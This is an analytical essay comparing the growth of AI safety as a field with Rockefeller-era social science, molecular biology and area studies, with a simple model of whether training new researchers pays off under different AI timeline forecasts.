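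With these three added to the 88 institutions, four of 91 have closed, or about 4 per cent. That is a minimum, since McAleese searched in 2025 and was unlikely to find groups that had already disappeared. A better count could start from the online directory described in *Map of AI Safety v2*, which includes a "graveyard" of discontinued projects. Long-term survival would still be hard to judge from a complete list, because 46 of the 88 institutions were founded in 2023 or later.

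Missing closures also distort the founding rate. Groups founded in 2016–2020 have had longer to close and be forgotten, so the count for those years is more likely to be too low than the count for later years. If a third of the groups founded in 2016–2020 were missing from the count, the true rate for those years would be 4.8 a year, and the increase since then would be threefold instead of more than fourfold.

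An institution can close without having failed. The Long-Term Future Fund, which has made grants since 2017, is winding down and will pass on its remaining money. *Closing the LTFF* explains that AI safety had few other funders when the fund began and that several have since appeared.

Company safety teams can disappear without any institution closing. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024. In 2026 it disbanded its Preparedness team, the third specialised safety team it has dissolved, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the website of Fame Systems, an IT company. OpenAI moved the team's duties to other departments, so the staff may well have continued the work. McAleese has a single entry for OpenAI on each list, so his count doesn't change when OpenAI creates or dissolves these teams.

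### Founding rates in the older fields

The Memorial added research centres to universities that already had social scientists. *Research Centres*, a chapter in a 2014 history of Rockefeller support for social science, identifies five between January 1923 and January 1929. The London School of Economics concentrated on economic research, Chicago on the city, North Carolina on race relations, and Columbia on the links between law, politics and other social sciences. Harvard's centre studied industrial psychology and tried replacing its older teaching on social ethics with empirical work. Including the child study institutes at about half a dozen universities and the Social Science Research Council, founded in 1923, the total is about 12 institutions in six years, or about two a year.

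Even that rate is slightly overstated, because some of the institutes were older than the programme. Iowa's child welfare research station, for example, opened in 1917. Social science also had societies and journals long before Ruml, including the American Economic Association (1885) and the American Journal of Sociology (1895).

Weaver created almost no institutions. He paid existing laboratories to take on new work, and the field got its own institutions only after his main programme had ended. The Journal of Molecular Biology first appeared in 1959, 26 years after his first grants. The Laboratory of Molecular Biology opened in Cambridge in 1962, having grown out of a small unit that Britain's Medical Research Council set up in 1947. The European Molecular Biology Organization, a society of leading researchers, followed in 1964.

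Area studies grew in two stages. Columbia's Russian Institute opened in 1946 and Harvard's Russian Research Center in 1948, and similar programmes covered other regions. From 1959, the federal government funded university centres under the National Defense Education Act, about 20 in the first year and roughly 100 by the late 1960s. Both counts are approximate and unverified. They imply an increase of eight to ten centres a year, which is an upper limit for new ones because many of the centres had opened before they received federal money.

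Professional societies in area studies began forming before the centres did. The Far Eastern Association, now the Association for Asian Studies, and its journal date from 1941. Specialists on the Slavic countries had a national association by 1948, but those on the Middle East had none until 1966. AI safety has had a similar association, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, since 2024, nine years after the start date used here for the field.

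| Programme | Period | New institutions | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science: the Memorial | 1923–1928 | about 12 | 2 |
| Molecular biology: Weaver's programme | 1933–1951 | few or none | near 0 |
| Area studies: federally funded centres | 1959 to late 1960s | at most 80 | at most 8–10 |
| AI safety | 2016–2020 | 16 | 3.2 |
| AI safety | 2021–2024 | 58 | 14.5 |

Organisations were not founded much faster in AI safety than in social science at the same age. The AI safety rate of 3.2 a year in 2016–2020 counts organisations with any source of money, while the social science rate of two a year counts only those the Memorial supported. Counting every new social science institution of the 1920s might remove the difference. A clear gap opened after 2020, when the founding rate in AI safety rose. Social science at that age had lost the Memorial and was entering the Depression.

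### Inside and outside universities

The foundations that built earlier fields put nearly all their institutions inside universities, and AI safety also began there. Of the 16 institutions founded in 2016–2020, at least five are university centres: one each at Berkeley, Cambridge and Georgetown, and two at Stanford. A sixth, the Centre for the Governance of AI, started within the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Of the 64 institutions founded from 2021 onwards, only two clearly belong to a university, a research group in Prague and a student group at Harvard. Most of the others are independent nonprofits or companies, and a few are government bodies.

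The shift from university centres to independent groups probably explains much of the faster founding rate. An independent group can start with a grant and one or two people, while a university centre needs a department willing to house it and often a professor to lead it. For example, Luthien, which tries to turn research on controlling AI systems into practical tools, has one staff member on McAleese's list.

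Independent groups usually close sooner than university centres. A centre's senior members often have permanent posts that the university pays for, so they stay if a grant ends, even if their research changes. An independent group that loses its grant has to dismiss everyone, as the Center for AI Policy and Arkose did. Many AI safety groups also depend on the same funder, Coefficient Giving, which supplied about 70 per cent of philanthropic commitments in 2025. A change in its priorities could therefore close several of them in the same year.

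Several of the older university centres still exist. Columbia's Russian Institute is now the Harriman Institute, Harvard's Russian Research Center is now the Davis Center, and North Carolina's social science institute, founded in 1924, is now the Odum Institute. But these are famous survivors, and there is no full list of the centres that foundations supported in those decades, so a survival rate would be as uncertain as the one for AI safety.

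The Future of Humanity Institute is the main evidence that a university can also shut down a centre. It opened at Oxford in 2005 for an initial three years and lasted 19, longer than almost any other organisation in the field. In its closing statement, the institute blamed growing administrative obstacles within the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* reproduces a description of how much administrative work was needed to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

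Oxford gave no reason for the closure in the statement quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. It thanked the researchers and said that others at the university would probably continue work on the subject. According to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, the institute accepted part of the blame in its final report and suggested that more attention to university politics might have prevented the closure. One commenter thought the end was inevitable once the faculty had banned hiring and fundraising. That seems right, since the institute could not replace the researchers who left after 2020, however much money donors might have offered.

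The institute's staff and ideas outlasted it. Its former researchers helped to build a group of new nonprofits, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which became independent, now has about 40 staff, four times McAleese's figure for the institute. Leaving the university was the safer choice for the Centre. A grant-funded centre inside a university needs the support of both the university and its donors, while a researcher with a permanent post is protected if a donor loses interest.

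### Why small groups inflate the founding rate

The 24 institutions from 2024 have about 171 staff. More than half of them work at the European AI Office or at Goodfire and Transluce, two groups that study the inner workings of AI models. The other 21 institutions have about 77 staff, roughly as many as the British AI Security Institute alone has across the two lists.

The Memorial's centres were much larger than new AI safety groups. Its yearly grant to the London School of Economics is worth around $27 million today by the rough rule for hiring costs. At AI safety's 2025 spending per person, that would support between 47 and 120 people, about as many as worked at 13 to 34 typical AI safety organisations in 2024. This somewhat overstates the school's size, because part of the grant went on buildings and books, but not by enough to account for the difference.

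Some new AI safety organisations add nobody to the field at first. When METR separated from the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI left Oxford, the number of organisations rose by two, but the same people carried on with the same work.

Counting new institutions can also understate a field's growth. Weaver's programme in molecular biology took on dozens of projects but founded almost no institutions. Similarly, the table's final column leaves out professors' groups in AI safety, which have about 95 staff in total.

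Comparing current staff is more reliable than comparing the number of institutions. The 16 institutions founded in 2016–2020 now have about 193 staff, or 39 per founding year, while those founded in 2024 have 171. That is 4.4 times the earlier yearly average, or 3.1 times without the European AI Office, compared with 7.5 times for the number of institutions. The staff ratios could still rise because the 2024 groups have had much less time to grow, but some of those groups will close.

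## Why the earlier fields took decades

Weaver's programme in molecular biology began in 1933, but James Watson and Francis Crick did not work out the structure of DNA, the field's most famous result, until 1953. The name "molecular biology" dates from 1938, and most of the field's Nobel Prizes came after 1953. A patron building a field has to find people, get them trained, and see that they have posts, then wait for them to produce work that other scientists accept and to train successors. These steps overlap, so we can't add their lengths together, but the dates from molecular biology show roughly how long each one took.

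### Finding people

The Rockefeller Foundation first spent about five years deciding what its natural sciences division was for. Kohler counts four directors or acting directors between the reorganisation of 1928 and Weaver's arrival. One of them, the plant physiologist Herman Spoehr, wanted to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned after 11 months. The trustees approved Weaver's programme in December 1933, so counting from that year leaves out the earlier delay.

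The search for scientists then took three years. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, Weaver and three full-time officers made 531 visits to 312 laboratories in the United States and 17 European countries, or between three and four visits a week. Few physicists or chemists were working on biological problems, and no existing group connected those who were, so the officers had to persuade people one at a time. But they could draw on the extensive contacts that two older Rockefeller boards had built in Europe and the United States, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center.

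Grants could begin before the search for people ended. Weaver had chosen 39 projects by the end of 1934: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in hormones and nutrition, and six in genetics. Finding people probably delayed the first research by only about a year.

### Training them and giving them posts

Most of Weaver's recruits already had doctorates, but they still had to learn new techniques, and only a few laboratories could teach them. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (Rheinberger, 2012) lists some of these places. Uppsala had the ultracentrifuge, which spins large molecules fast enough to separate them. Cambridge and the California Institute of Technology were strong in using X-rays to study proteins. Often only one team knew how to run such an instrument, so scientists had to travel to the machines, and the foundation paid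 for young Europeans to spend a year in a leading laboratory. The instruments became standard, widespread equipment only in the late 1950s, about 25 years after the programme began.

Kohler writes that by the late 1930s there was a new generation of biochemists, many of them from the Rockefeller programme, who could use the ultracentrifuge and trace chemicals through the body with isotopes. That suggests a training lag of about five years between paying for someone's training and that person's first useful independent work. This is short for a new science, and it applies to people who were already scientists.

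Permanent posts took much longer. In 1938 Weaver called biophysics "still for the most part an orphan subject" and observed that able young physicists hesitated to enter it because they had little chance of a permanent job. To build up biophysics, the foundation would have had to endow professorships, build laboratories and recruit systematically, which it was unwilling to do. Weaver put most of his money into biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics, where departments and jobs already existed. This was sensible, but it left the new field without posts of its own.

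Governments eventually supplied research institutions for molecular biology. Britain's Medical Research Council set up a small unit in Cambridge in 1947, 14 years into the Rockefeller Foundation's programme. Rheinberger writes that European governments began to treat the field as a national concern around 1960, and that all the major European countries founded research institutes for it over the next decade.

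### Producing work that others accept

In 1934 the trustees asked outside experts what they thought of Weaver's plan. Simon Flexner, who chaired the group, objected that physical and chemical methods were general tools and did not amount to a new programme. He also thought it odd for mathematicians and physicists to dominate research in biology. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School and a trustee, was more supportive but expected "a slow, painstaking accumulation of knowledge" that would probably become very important within a few decades. He doubted that large sums would bring quick answers to any major problem.

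Edsall was right about the timing. Weaver conceded in 1936 that much of the research he had funded added to the amount of work in biology without changing its nature. He believed a few projects had begun to change the science more deeply, "although as yet potentially rather than actually". A second group of experts warmly approved of the programme in 1938, but this is only weak evidence that biologists in general had come to support it, because Weaver guided the review himself.

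Scientists also need time to check one another's results. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute, a separate research centre in New York, published evidence that genes are made of DNA. Many biologists remained doubtful until Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase reached the same conclusion by a different method in 1952. Later results sometimes won acceptance faster. François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained in 1961 how bacteria switch genes on and off. García Deister (2011) points out in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* that their paper offered two versions of the mechanism and that no experiment had yet decided between them. Jacob and Monod had settled on one by 1963 and shared a Nobel Prize in 1965. By then the field had many laboratories that could test such a claim.

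People who took part in molecular biology's growth disagreed about when it began. In a letter replying to the cancer researcher V. R. Potter, Weaver (1965) wrote that the field became discernible as a discipline in the mid-1930s and grew rapidly in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Potter had dated the modern era from 1944, but "not really until 1950", and credited the expansion to money freed from the polio programme and to growing support for cancer research. The two men differed over how much the 1930s had mattered, but on either account fast growth began 11 to 20 years after Weaver's first grants.

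A second generation appeared at about the same time. Watson took his doctorate in 1950, 17 years after the programme began. His supervisor was Salvador Luria, an Italian doctor who had emigrated to the United States and become one of the field's founders. In 1953 Watson, trained as a biologist, and Crick, trained as a physicist, solved the structure of DNA together, which was the kind of collaboration Weaver had wanted.

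### Did Rockefeller money produce the Nobel Prizes?

The best-known evidence for the programme's success is a count by the geneticist George Beadle. Rees reports that Beadle identified 18 people who had worked on some aspect of molecular biology and won Nobel Prizes between 1954 and 1965. Fifteen of them had received help from the Rockefeller Foundation. Weaver thought the timing mattered more than the number, because the help had come on average more than 19 years before the prize.

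The count is plausible, but it depends on how broadly one defines the field, and Rees repeats it without naming the laureates. Prizes for genetics, nucleic acids and the structure of proteins account for all but about three of the 18. Beadle must have added a few people whose work was less central to the field, perhaps including Alexander Todd, who won the chemistry prize in 1957 for work on the building blocks of DNA. Beadle also had a personal stake in the count, because he had won a prize in 1958 and Weaver's division had supported his early work.

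The waits behind the 19-year average varied widely. Watson was 15 years old 19 years before his prize, so if he was one of the 15 prizewinners, others must have waited much longer. The average also exaggerates how long the research took. Most of Beadle's wait came after his main discovery. The foundation supported him from the mid-1930s, he and Edward Tatum published their work on genes and enzymes in 1941, and the prize followed 17 years later.

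Even a perfect count wouldn't prove that the money caused the discoveries, because the foundation was among the leading patrons of academic science before the war and its officers sought out the best scientists. If it had supported four out of five of the most promising scientists in these subjects and made no difference to their work, we would still expect about 14 of the 18 laureates to have been grantees. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing grantees with equally able scientists whom the foundation turned down, and estimating how many of the grantees would have found another patron.

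Max Delbrück, a physicist who turned to biology and won a Nobel Prize in 1969, wrote to Weaver in 1967 that he could hardly have made his contributions without the foundation's support, which began in 1937. He was writing to the man who had funded him, and Rees warns that such comments are hard to assess. But his claim is believable, because he was changing fields at a time when few employers wanted a physicist who studied viruses.

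The historian Pnina Abir-Am has questioned the foundation's importance since 1982. She accepts that it was one of the steadiest sources of money while biology was becoming molecular, and that it sped up this change. But she argues that its policy was to move techniques from physics into biology, and that it contributed little directly to the emergence of molecular biology as a discipline in the 1960s. García Deister notes that four historians published replies, so the question is still disputed. The timing partly supports Abir-Am, because the field's own journal and most of its institutes appeared after the programme closed. But the discipline would probably have formed later without the people and techniques that Weaver paid for.

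### War, Sputnik and other outside events

Muehlhauser concluded in 2017 that the usual methods of building a field often work, and that fields differ greatly in how much of their growth came from deliberate effort rather than outside events. He chose his cases partly because good histories of them existed, which probably favours fields that succeeded, but his second conclusion fits area studies very well.

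During the Second World War, the American armed forces needed people who knew Japanese, Russian and other languages that few universities taught. In 1943 the army began sending soldiers to universities for intensive courses in foreign languages and regions. It cut back its college training sharply in early 1944, when it needed the men as infantry, but universities kept the new teaching methods and some of the teachers. The Rockefeller Foundation held its planning conference that year, and Columbia's Russian Institute opened in 1946.

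Congress passed the National Defense Education Act within 11 months of the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957, and in 1959 the government began funding about 20 university centres for foreign language and area studies. By then, foundations had been supporting such centres for 13 years. The launch led to changes within two years that the foundations could not have achieved alone, because it brought in a funder with far more money and gave universities a reason to hire. But the government moved this quickly partly because the foundations had already built centres for it to fund.

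Neither event made languages easier to learn. The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains diplomats, allows about 44 weeks of full-time classes for Russian and 88 for Japanese or Arabic. A specialist also needs a doctorate and usually a period of research abroad. If this training took six years, students who started on the first federal fellowships in 1959 would have finished in 1965.

Outside political events also both helped and delayed molecular biology. Many scientists fled countries that the Nazis ruled or threatened, and Rheinberger observes that a large share of the field's founders were émigrés, including Delbrück, Luria and the chemist Max Perutz. The foundation helped many refugees settle, but it could not have arranged such a migration through fellowships. The war then delayed the field by cutting off many of the scientists who had stayed on the continent.

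In bioethics, official pressure spread hospital ethics committees quickly. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, a 1983 survey found that only 4.3 per cent of larger American hospitals had one. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting them up, and by 1985 the share of hospitals with a committee had reached 60 per cent. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of hospital, but that difference can't explain such a large rise. A hospital can set up a committee in a few months, using people it already employs.

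### Fast spending in social science

The Memorial showed in the 1920s that a patron could spend a lot on a young field very quickly. Some of the benefit also came quickly, because the extra full-time teachers at the London School of Economics could start work with students almost at once.

Changing how a whole discipline trains its researchers, which Frank's 1923 survey had shown to be necessary, is slow. A student who began a five-year doctorate in 1924 with one of the Memorial's first fellowships would have finished in 1929. After two years of teaching, that graduate might have taken on a doctoral student, who would have finished in 1936. By then the Memorial had been closed for seven years, and the Depression had made academic jobs scarce. This timetable is only an illustration, but even without the Depression it is hard to shorten it to less than a decade.

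Bioethics took about as long. Required ethics courses took 12 years to spread to most American medical schools, and a single course is much easier to add than a new way of training researchers.

### Which delays money could shorten

The table gives the documented lengths for molecular biology. Most are counted from 1933, so the later ones include the earlier steps.

| Step | How it is measured | Time | Could money shorten it? |
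|---|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Weaver's first round of visits | 3 years | Yes |
| Training them | First grants to a new generation of biochemists | about 5 years | Partly |
| Creating posts | 1933 to the Cambridge unit, then to the European institutes | 14 years to about 30 | Yes |
| Producing accepted work | 1933 to the structure of DNA | 20 years | A little |
| Checking one major result | Avery's evidence to Hershey and Chase's | 8 years | A little |
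| Training a second generation | 1933 to Watson's doctorate | 17 years | Hardly |

More officers could have visited the laboratories in one year instead of three. Fellowships allowed scientists to train when they would otherwise have had to earn a living, and grants paid for some of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. The lack of posts caused the clearest delay that money could have shortened. Weaver knew in 1938 what biophysics needed, and he recommended the field to a newer foundation as a cause for patrons with faith and patience.

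A larger budget would have made much less difference to learning, replication and acceptance. A fellow needs roughly the same time to master an instrument however large the grant, and a student can't supervise others before finishing. Money can pay for a second laboratory to repeat an experiment, but someone has to think of a convincing test first. More money might even have slowed Weaver down. Kohler argues that the shortage of funds in 1933 and 1934 helped Weaver by forcing him to drop earth science and other sidelines and concentrate on one theme.

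A new field can also lose acceptance among neighbouring disciplines. Muehlhauser found that advocates of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules) sought public attention before doing much technical work. They also disparaged scientists in the nearest established fields, and the resulting hostility may have stunted both subjects. More money for publicity would probably have made this worse. Weaver paid biologists and physical scientists to work together, which was slower but gave established scientists a stake in the new field.

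### The delays AI safety has avoided

AI safety has saved the most time on basic training. Many of its technical researchers learned machine learning in ordinary university courses or at companies, at someone else's expense, and could start on safety problems after a few months of further study. Weaver also recruited people who were already trained, though, and his programme still took 20 years to reach its most famous result. Access to tools has changed more. In 1935 a chemist who wanted to use an ultracentrifuge might have had to move to Sweden, while a safety researcher today can download an AI model and run experiments on rented computers. But the companies that build the most capable models control who can study them closely, so for some kinds of research people still have to go where the equipment is.

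Finding people has also become easier, mostly because they now come forward themselves. Training programmes can choose from many applicants, which Weaver could not do in a field that didn't yet have a name. But Arkose, the nonprofit that tried to interest experienced researchers in safety, held around 17 calls a month, hardly more than the 15 visits a month that Weaver's team made to laboratories in person.

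Independent nonprofits and companies have also created jobs without waiting for universities to set up departments. These jobs are less secure than professorships, but a new group can offer them within months of receiving a grant.

Online publishing has removed most of the wait between finishing a paper and having others read it, but other researchers still need as long to repeat the work or find its mistakes. The neighbouring discipline, machine learning, does seem to have accepted safety research fairly quickly, since its leading conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year. They reached that level about ten years after major funding began, whereas molecular biology took between 11 and 20 years to reach its period of fast growth. But reviewers can accept a paper without agreeing that its method will make advanced AI safe.

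Within universities, AI safety has saved less time on producing a second generation than on any other step. Under the same assumptions as for the Memorial's fellows, someone who began a doctorate on AI safety in 2016 would have finished in 2021, and their first doctoral student would graduate in 2028. Fellowship programmes shorten the wait by asking researchers to mentor newcomers soon after their own training, sometimes within a year or two. The fellows learn sooner, but their mentors have had much less time to find out which of their own ideas were wrong.

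## Whether short timelines justify growing this fast

Many people in AI safety think that very capable AI may arrive before the field could achieve much if it grew only as fast as the older ones did. A short timeline is a forecast that AI will reach a stated level of capability within a few years. Some people with short timelines conclude that the field should grow as fast as it can. Others think that newcomers would now be ready too late, and that the money should go to people who can already do the work.

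### Two conclusions from the same urgency

The argument for speed has three premises: very capable AI may cause severe harm soon, safety work done after that point is worth little, and extra people and money now reduce the risk. If all three are true, a researcher who joins in 2026 is worth far more than one who joins in 2036, and a funder should accept some waste to get more researchers early. Berger and Oehlsen make a similar argument. They describe a severe shortage of people and institutions, and compare AI safety with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers. Their remedies include fellowships, help with graduate study and career advice.

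The premise that later work would come too late is probably too strong. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects very capable AI to disrupt plans that mature after it arrives, but disruption doesn't make those plans worthless. Later research would come too late if people permanently lost control of AI, but after a smaller disaster, the world might need safety researchers more than before.

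The two sides disagree about whether adding people reduces the risk. Newcomers reduce it only if they become useful in time. Experienced researchers do much of the teaching, so training gives up some research now in return for more later. If little time is left, that is a bad trade, and short timelines are a reason to train fewer people.

Funders can avoid some of the drawbacks of growing fast by recruiting people who are already researchers. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months and gave the pace of AI progress as a reason to act. Applicants first wrote 300 words, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks and decide within about two months. It welcomed researchers who had barely thought about AI safety, because it had seen many people switch into the field and do useful work. The call also covered slower investments, such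 as start-up money for new university laboratories. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or even decades to produce usable techniques, but suggested that there may still be enough time.

### A simple model of training

The following model is only an illustration, but it shows what the disagreement depends on. An experienced researcher has T years until a deadline, after which safety research no longer helps. Working alone, the researcher produces T years of research. The alternative is to spend the first L years training m newcomers and then return to research. Each newcomer works from then on at a relative productivity of q, where 1 would match the experienced researcher. The group produces (T − L)(1 + mq) years of research, which is more than T if

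T > L(1 + 1/(mq))

In a slow programme, roughly like a short doctorate, three newcomers might train for three years and then work at half the experienced researcher's productivity. With L = 3, m = 3 and q = 0.5, the threshold is five years. A six-month fellowship might produce three people who work at 30 per cent of that researcher's productivity. With L = 0.5, m = 3 and q = 0.3, the threshold is about 1.1 years. The table shows how much research each choice produces.

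| Years until the deadline | Research alone | Three-year training | Half-year training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 6.65 |
| 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 10.45 |
| 12 | 12 | 22.5 | 21.85 |

Slow training produces better researchers, but it overtakes the fellowship only if the deadline is at least about 11 years away. If training took five years, as it did for Weaver's biochemists, the threshold would be more than eight years.

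The fellowship's result depends on a guess about q, how productive its graduates are relative to their mentor. With two years left, they need to be only about 11 per cent as productive for the training to be worthwhile. That seems easy to achieve, but a graduate who needs constant supervision could fall short, and one who leaves the field contributes nothing.

The model overstates the threshold in one respect, because it assumes that mentors stop their own research, which they rarely do. If a mentor gives up a fraction f of the working week, the threshold becomes L(1 + f/(mq)). At one day a week, the threshold is 3.4 years for the slow programme and just over seven months for the fellowship. However little time the mentor spends, it can't fall below L unless newcomers do useful work while they train. Many fellows do produce some research, which helps short programmes most.

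The model also leaves out trainees who teach others. If the four people in the slow programme each train three more before doing any research, there are 16 people after six years, and the second round is worthwhile if the deadline is more than seven and a quarter years away. Repeating the fellowship in the same way gives absurd results, since five rounds would turn one researcher into 1,024 in two and a half years. Long before that, the programme would run out of suitable recruits, jobs and mentors who know enough to teach. Compounding is still a good reason to train people early.

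### An uncertain deadline

Nobody knows T, and planning for its most likely value can be a mistake. If the deadline is equally likely to be two or 12 years away, research alone produces an average of seven years of work. The three-year programme averages 11.25, even though half the time it produces nothing. The fellowship does best, with an average of 12.35.

These averages give a year of research the same value whichever deadline is real. There are good reasons to value it more if the deadline is close. Fewer people would have worked on the problem by then, governments and companies would be less prepared, and today's research would apply more directly to the systems that mattered. In this example, a year of research would have to be worth more than five times as much under the two-year deadline for research alone to beat the slow programme. Someone who thinks nearly all the danger lies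 in the next few years could reasonably value it that highly.

A more general version gives the deadline the same chance of arriving in every year. If that annual rate is h, the chance that the deadline has not arrived by the end of training is e^(−hL), and the expected time remaining is the same as it was at the start. Training therefore wins if (1 + mq)e^(−hL) > 1, or equivalently if the average wait, 1/h, exceeds

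L ÷ ln(1 + mq)

The threshold is an average wait of 3.3 years for the slow programme and 0.8 years for the fellowship. Both are shorter than the thresholds for a known deadline, because a trained group gains more from a late deadline than it loses from an early one. These figures assume a constant risk, which is a simplification. Many forecasters think the next few years are riskier than those that follow.

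### What forecasters expected in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when AI will automate parts of AI development. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Each forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached by his median date.

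In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) proposed a simple way to calculate dates like these in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They suggested measuring how many times faster AI makes coding, subtracting one, and assuming that this excess grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was already doubling coding speed, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would need a speed-up of 20 times. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.2 times, the date would be about a year later. Halstead was more cautious than the group's full model, giving a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

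By November the group expected much faster progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's guess that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. All the forecasters now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. The new forecast depends heavily on one rough estimate for one company. The group also published it quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though it doubted that they would change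 the main conclusions.

Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, and he gives an 80 per cent chance that it will arrive in three to 100 years. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept the same median but could not rule out arrival within nine months.

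A larger panel gave much later dates for a different milestone. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must outperform them on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. On the same assumption, the median date for superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, is 2047. Someone who held the median expert view on both questions would put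 the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent.

The panel may be underestimating how fast AI is progressing. Its median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed in four out of five attempts at software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. But one software test is weak evidence about every office job.

The table compares these dates with the thresholds for a full-time mentor and a known deadline, counting from November 2026.

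| Milestone | Expected or median date | Years left | Does three-year training pay? | Does half-year training pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | about 0.1–1.1 | No | Only at the very end of 2027 |
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo in April | mid-2028 | 1.6 | No | Yes |
| Automated Coder, Lifland in April | mid-2030 | 3.6 | No | Yes |
| Transformative AI | 2038 | about 12 | Yes | Yes |
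| AGI, superforecasters | 2047 | about 21 | Yes | Yes |
| AGI, experts | 2050 | about 24 | Yes | Yes |

The model's deadline is the point at which extra human research stops reducing the risk, and none of these milestones matches it exactly. If safety researchers remained useful for two years after an Automated Coder arrived, Lifland's April median would leave 5.6 years, and slow training would barely be worthwhile. AGI as the panel defines it probably comes too late to serve as a deadline, because AI could transform research long before it outperformed most professionals in every office job. The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would allow more time.

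How quickly forecasts change matters as much as the dates they give. In three months, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder moved more than a year earlier. A student who started a three-year course because of one forecast would see it revised many times before finishing.

### When to spend labour and money

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, published in 2014, a year before AI safety's first large grants, Ord asked when work against threats to humanity's survival is most useful. He gave one main reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. People who work long before a threat arrives may choose the wrong problem or method. He also gave four reasons to start early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens, new skills are useful for longer, and early recruits can bring in others. The fourth reason, of which Ord was least certain,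 is that some research has to proceed in stages that extra people cannot do all at once.

He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. An hour spent early on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended more work on direction, skills and growth over the next decade, and more specific research in the following decades.

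This was a strong argument for field-building in 2015, but it depended on having plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years away. The decade he set aside for growth has now passed. The same reasoning now favours direct research for someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, while someone who shares Ord's median of 2038 still has time to recoup the effort put into growth.

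In a 2026 essay, Ord defends some slow work. He lists founding a research field, completing a doctorate and training students among the projects that produce results only after several years. His main example is a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time once they account for timelines.

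This discount is too small for training, because a book can have most of its effect soon after it comes out, while a researcher's contribution builds up over a career. Someone who finishes training a year before the deadline can still contribute, but has little time to make the training worthwhile. Ord also notes that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, which makes direct work today more valuable and in some cases matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

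The economist Philip Trammell argues for a much slower approach, patient philanthropy, in which donors invest their money and give it away later. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good* gives the example of $1,000 invested at 5 per cent a year, which grows to about $17 million in 200 years. Over five years it grows to only $1,276. If there is a one in five chance that the money will be useless by then, its expected value is $1,021, so waiting gains almost nothing. If there is an even chance that it will be useless within two years, its expected value after two years is $551.

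Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, restates a standard formula for how fast someone who spends alone should use up a fund. The best rate is a constant share of what remains:

α = (rγ − r + δ) ÷ γ

Here r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which the spender discounts the future, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. If γ = 1, the interest rate cancels out and α equals δ. A constant chance that money will become useless has the same effect as discounting the future. A 20 per cent chance over five years implies spending about 4.5 per cent of the fund a year, while a 50 per cent chance over two years implies about 35 per cent. Short timelines therefore justify spending much faster, whether on training or on research.

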